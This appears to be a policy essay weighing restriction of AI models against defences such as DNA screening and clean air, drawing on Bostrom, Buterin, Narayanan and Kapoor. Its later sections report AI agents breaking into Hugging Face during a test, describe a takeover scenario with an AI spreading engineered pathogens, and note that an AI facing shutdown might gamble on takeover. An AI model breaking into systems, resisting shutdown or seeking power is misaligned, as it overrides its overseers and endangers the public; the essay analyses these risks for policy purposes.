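Restriction relies on several barriers, including chip controls, security against theft and safeguards on closed models, but a single developer can bypass them all by publishing a dangerous model. If 12 developers can build such a model, and each has an independent 5% chance of publishing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. With three developers, it is 14%. Restriction is therefore fairly strong while few companies can build the model, and it weakens as the cost of training falls.

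A defence that many organisations run separately tends to fail only in part. If 60 of 1,200 hospitals never adopt the payroll approval rule, fraudsters can rob those 60, but the other 1,140 are still protected. This advantage is smaller when the harm can spread. A country that monitors disease poorly can let an epidemic grow until it reaches countries that monitor it well.

Separate defences can also share a weakness. In their 2025 essay for the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows. They fear that restriction would leave fewer AI models on the market, so a flaw in one would expose every product built on it. Some defences carry the same risk, since a few companies supply the screening software for much of the DNA industry.

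Suppose an attacker must get past three barriers, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the attacker gets through once in a thousand attempts. If there is also a 5% chance that one fault disables all three, the attacker gets through about 5.1% of the time, or 51 times as often. A fourth barrier with the same fault would hardly help. A different kind of barrier that doesn't share the fault would help much more. For example, an air filter in a classroom still works when someone has fooled the screening software.

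### Defence without central control

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also wants to spread defences widely, partly for political reasons. In *d/acc* (short for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration"), Buterin (2025) argues that people should develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, and prefer those that don't give a central authority more power. He thinks free societies do best when defence is easy, because when attack is easier, people either live in constant conflict or submit to whoever is strong enough to protect them.

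He illustrates this with an imaginary outbreak in 2042. The day after scientists sequence a new virus, people can download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Within weeks, any modern medical facility should be able to make a vaccine from open-source instructions. Most people rely on the filtered air in their buildings. About 60% also put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. This is enough to end the outbreak without anyone ordering a lockdown.

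The 60% may be optimistic. Promoting masks in Bangladeshi villages raised their use to only 42%, though a device that detects the virus in the room might be more persuasive than a general campaign. Someone would also have to put filters in schools and hospitals long before the outbreak. Buterin says much more about which technologies people should build than about who will buy them. Buterin, Dew and Pande later used the term "sanctuary technology" for systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom (*Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, 2026).

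Decentralised tools can also be dangerous. Equipment that lets any clinic make a vaccine from downloaded instructions might make something harmful from other instructions. Screening DNA orders works because most laboratories buy from a limited number of suppliers, and it would stop working if every laboratory had its own unrestricted machine. The new American rules for benchtop synthesisers are a compromise that lets laboratories own the machines but not use them freely.

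### Inventions that allow no defence

Buterin assumes that people can find a defence against most threats. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if there were no defence against some inventions. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

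In Bostrom's main example, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard tries to keep this secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stay silent without telling them why. A government could ban nuclear physics, but students would work out the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. The government could not realistically remove all the glass, metal and batteries from the world. Bostrom expects that the public would accept constant surveillance after a few cities were destroyed.

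Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, nothing reliably makes states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

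Bostrom considers four responses. He thinks two of them, restricting technology and changing people's motives, are of limited use. A general solution, in his view, would need the other two, extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. For the policing, he imagines everyone having to wear a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output.

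He does not recommend the tags. He also does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident it is false. He accepts that such surveillance could help despots stay in power, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative.

Bostrom's argument is a good reason to doubt that defence will always be enough. But it supports restricting AI models less than it may seem to, because Szilard's secret gets out much as a dangerous model would. Several people can reproduce it, and any one of them can spread it. Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure". If AI helped someone find a black ball, restricting the model would buy some time, but governments would then have to monitor people.

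Biological weapons are not yet as easy to make as Szilard's bomb, because an attacker usually has to buy synthetic DNA from a company, whereas glass and batteries are available everywhere. Bostrom suggests more limited measures for biology, such as background checks on staff at some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

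Some advocates of restriction reply that defences like these can be as intrusive as controls on AI. Immune systems might fail to recognise mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary ones. If preventing it meant checking every DNA order, monitoring every laboratory and searching for hidden ones, they argue, a government might as well use those powers to control the AI models that could design it.

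Whether restricting AI models or monitoring biology laboratories is less intrusive will probably change with time. Perhaps a dozen companies now publish, or could soon publish, models near the frontier, while there are many thousands of biology laboratories. If training costs fall sixfold a year, then four years from now a small rack of servers may be enough to train a model similar to today's, and monitoring laboratories might be less intrusive. Monitoring them would also catch people who use no AI.

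### A model of expected attacks

A simple formula helps compare restriction with defence. If N is the number of would-be attackers in a year, a is the chance that one of them gets access to a capable enough model, and s is the chance that an attacker with access succeeds, then the expected number of successful attacks is

E = N × a × s

If there are 100 would-be attackers, each with a 50% chance of access and a 2% chance of success once they have it, the expected number of successful attacks a year, E, is 100 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 1. Restriction lowers the chance of access, a, and defence lowers the chance of success, s. Halving either one cuts E to 0.5 and halving both cuts it to 0.25, so the first measure prevents half an attack a year and the second only a quarter. If the two cost the same, a government might sensibly adopt one and spend the rest of the money on another problem.

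A delay, by contrast, changes when attackers get access but not how many eventually do. It only postpones attacks unless somebody is building a defence in the meantime. Suppose a widely available capability leads to one successful attack a year, and defenders start work when it is first developed and need three years to stop nearly all attacks. They can expect three successful attacks if the capability spreads at once, but only one if it spreads after two years.

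Most restrictions on AI models only delay access, and a delay is more useful when good defences are on the way. This usually matters more than the fact that good defences make a permanent cut in access less useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise theory to calculate from, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason not to rely on particular values of N, a and s for a biological attack, though payroll fraud is common enough that banks and police could estimate them. The difference between cutting access permanently and delaying it does not depend on the exact values.

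The formula also applies the same average chances to every attacker. Suppose that 20 of the 100 are experts, who always get access and succeed 8% of the time. The other 80 are amateurs, of whom 30 get access, and an amateur with access succeeds 0.5% of the time. The average chances of access and success across all 100 are still 50% and 2%, but E is now 1.75 (1.6 from the experts and 0.15 from the amateurs). A restriction that halves amateurs' access would prevent 0.075 attacks a year, compared with 0.875 for a defence that halves everyone's chance of success.

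The restriction would be much more valuable if AI made amateurs as capable as experts. The 30 amateurs would then succeed 2.4 times a year, and halving their access would prevent 1.2 of those attacks. Trials of how much AI helps novices are therefore very important to the choice. The trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit, but it tested only models from mid-2025.

### When one attack is enough

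Counting attacks makes sense for fraud, where two thefts of the same size are about twice as bad as one. For a deadly pandemic, people care more about whether it happens at all. If attacks succeed independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−E), where E is the expected number of successful attacks.

| Expected attacks without measures | Neither halved | Access or success halved | Both halved |
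|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 22% |
| 4 | 98% | 86% | 63% |

When E starts at 1, the first measure lowers the chance of a disaster by 24 percentage points and the second by another 17. When E starts at 4, the first lowers it by 12 points and the second by another 23. With that many attempts, a disaster is still very likely after only one measure. Governments therefore have a better case for combining restriction with defence when the threat is a pandemic than when it is fraud.

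Bostrom is more pessimistic. He thinks halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from a technology of easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive the technology would be, or therefore how many attackers it would take. The number needed might, for example, be equally likely to fall within any power of ten between one and a million. Halving the number of attackers would then prevent destruction only if the number needed lay between the new total and the old one. That span is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is about 5% of a range of six powers and 10% of a range of three. Halving attackers' access to a model or their chance of success would help just as little. To cover half of the wider range, defenders would have to make successful attacks a thousand times rarer.

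One advantage of restriction is that keeping a model closed makes all of its dangerous uses harder, including those nobody has thought of. Most defences cover only a particular kind of attack; DNA screening, for example, does not protect a power grid. But someone still has to recognise that a model is dangerous before keeping it closed, and developers mostly test for dangers they already know about. General defences such as clean air also help against unforeseen threats, and a hospital with offline copies of its records can recover from many kinds of computer attack.

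People also have fewer chances to learn from mistakes when a single attack could be disastrous. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that technologies usually become safer because people release early versions, see what goes wrong and improve them. The software industry learned from computer worms in this way, but the first serious failure of a potentially catastrophic biotechnology may kill millions of people. Defences against it have to be ready beforehand, so a delay that gives people time to build them is especially valuable.

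### When the AI system itself is the danger

Misuse requires a person with a harmful aim. In a loss of control, an AI system pursues aims that neither its developer nor its user intended, and people can't stop it. Limiting who can get a model doesn't prevent this, because it can happen while only the developer has the model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, no outsider had stolen or downloaded the model. To prevent loss of control, restrictions would have to cover how companies build and run the most capable systems.

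For this reason, Toner argues for relying on adaptation only when the danger is misuse. She says people have long experience of technologies that give criminals powerful tools, but none of machines more capable than themselves. She is "much less sanguine" that society could adapt to such machines. She also doubts that some chip features would stop terrorists, but thinks that with much more technical work they might help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI.

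Narayanan and Kapoor think the same defences, such as secure infrastructure, should be the main protection against both dangers. They regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative because companies will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly, its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

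The July break-in partly supports them, since people discovered it and responded. But the agents broke in during a test, and gradual adoption gives little protection against a system that can cause serious harm before anyone decides to rely on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that protecting against misuse can increase the risk of losing control of AI, and vice versa. Many of their resilience policies should help with both, including research on AI risks, more technical experts in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Others, such as promoting open-weight models and having several competing regulators, could reduce misuse but make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. Governments can do this with regulators, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been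 released.

### Whether the world could defend itself against an uncontrolled AI

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, makes a more ambitious case for defence. He is replying to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, in which an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with engineered pathogens in 2030 and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly as they are today. He argues that if AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-best AI can install filters and sensors in buildings.

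He suggests that better air could cut the spread of a disease fourfold, immediate detection of infections threefold, and a general boost to people's immune systems 1.5-fold. Together these would cut it 18-fold. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this would stop or nearly stop even measles from spreading. The three figures are rough guesses, and they depend on almost everyone having the protection and on the effects not overlapping.

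His argument also depends on three conditions. Physical security must be run by many local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control. The AI must be unable to disable all their computers at once, and people must still want to defend themselves. For the second condition, he expects software developers with good AI tools will eventually find the dangerous flaws in critical programs before release, though he admits this is more optimistic than most expert opinion. For the third, he wants everyone to have an AI on their own device that warns them of attempts to manipulate them.

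Buterin thinks that defenders would not have to win completely, because a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. But *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, another forum essay, argues that a system that expects its developers to shut it down may prefer a small chance of taking over to certain defeat. Such a system might be weak enough for people to stop, and its failed attempt would at least give them a warning.

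The same essay points out a legal problem. An AI that defends people on behalf of a company must obey the law, as its owners do, so it may not be allowed to take the steps needed to stop a rogue system. A government could authorise those steps, but it would have to do so before the emergency. Buterin's defence also depends on the second-best AI staying loyal. Leading developers use similar training methods, so whatever turned one system against people might affect the others.

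Buterin thinks defence is unrealistic mainly when one actor gets far ahead of others. He therefore wants capabilities to spread enough to preserve a balance of power, and thinks general hostility to open-weight models is risky. This is almost the opposite of limiting frontier AI to a few trusted actors. But he doesn't want to speed up frontier AI, and he favours slowing the development of superintelligence.

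Buterin takes seriously the objection that d/acc may need more time than there is. Some critics of his original essay expected AI as capable as people within three years and superintelligence three years after that. If they are right, building defences isn't enough, and governments also have to slow the dangerous work. He would first make people legally liable for the damage AI causes. If liability were insufficient, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received new signatures every week from three international bodies, including at least one with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so no country could authorise its own and stop everyone else's. Consumer chips would be exempt.

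More efficient algorithms would limit the effect of this pause too. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, they would make up for a tenfold loss of compute in 1.3 years and a hundredfold loss in 2.6. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly than that during a pause, because researchers also need compute to test new methods. Buterin worries more that armed forces, which he sees as the main source of risk, would exempt themselves.

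### Concentrated power and lost benefits

Restriction gives someone the power to decide who may use the best models. The Stimson Center fears that a few companies and American government agencies will end up with this power. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, its safeguards passed risky requests to a weaker model and notified the user. But when a request looked like distillation, the safeguards switched models without any notice. AI researchers protested, and two days after the release Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible.

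The next day, the government imposed the controls that took Fable 5 offline. It had recently clashed with Anthropic over the military use of Claude, so outsiders could not be sure whether the controls were a safety measure or a punishment. The published standard that the senators demanded would help outsiders judge such cases, because a company could show that it had met the standard.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask advocates of restriction to say where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or limit researchers' movement between countries. They expect that without clear limits, each advance in AI will bring demands for more government power. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

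This argument is persuasive against broad rules based on predictions. It is less persuasive once tests have shown what a model can do, although people can still disagree about how much harm would follow. A rule against publishing models that fail a specified biological test also has the kind of clear limit its proponents ask for.

Restriction also has drawbacks for honest users. The Stimson Center notes that many countries outside the West prefer open-weight models because they are cheaper and easier to adapt to local needs. If only a few companies have the most capable models, only their employees can study those models closely, which may slow safety research. How much people lose depends on how long the restriction lasts. A temporary restriction might delay a hospital's access to a better model by eight months, while a permanent one could prevent it altogether.

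Some defences concentrate power too. Bostrom's tags are the extreme case, but DNA suppliers also have to keep records on their customers, and Project Glasswing initially gave many of its advantages to the largest technology companies. Buterin's test of whether a measure gives a central authority more power is therefore useful for both restrictions and defences.

### Getting defences built

Government has to do much more to build resilience than to restrict one company. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the American government's poor record at such work on the procedures and opportunities to block decisions that have built up over decades. Writing in 2026, they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

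They use this mainly to explain why governments neglect resilience, but it is also a reason to expect less from resilience. A programme that would halve attackers' chance of success, but has only a 30% chance of being carried out, reduces the expected number of successful attacks by 15%. A restriction certain to reduce access by 20% would do better while it lasted.

A government that can't carry out a defence programme would probably also struggle to maintain a restriction for many years. It would need inspectors, cooperation from allies and new rules whenever companies found a way round the old ones. Weak governments are better suited to short restrictions, and to defences that need action from only a few organisations, such as browser developers or the suppliers of DNA screening software.

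Buterin proposes that if an AI hacks into equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, the equipment's owner should be liable for some of the damage. This would spread the work of defence more widely without requiring officials to manage it, because owners would have a reason to secure their systems and could each decide how. Large companies could hire security staff or buy insurance. A small hospital may be unable to afford either, or to replace its old computers, even under the threat of a lawsuit.
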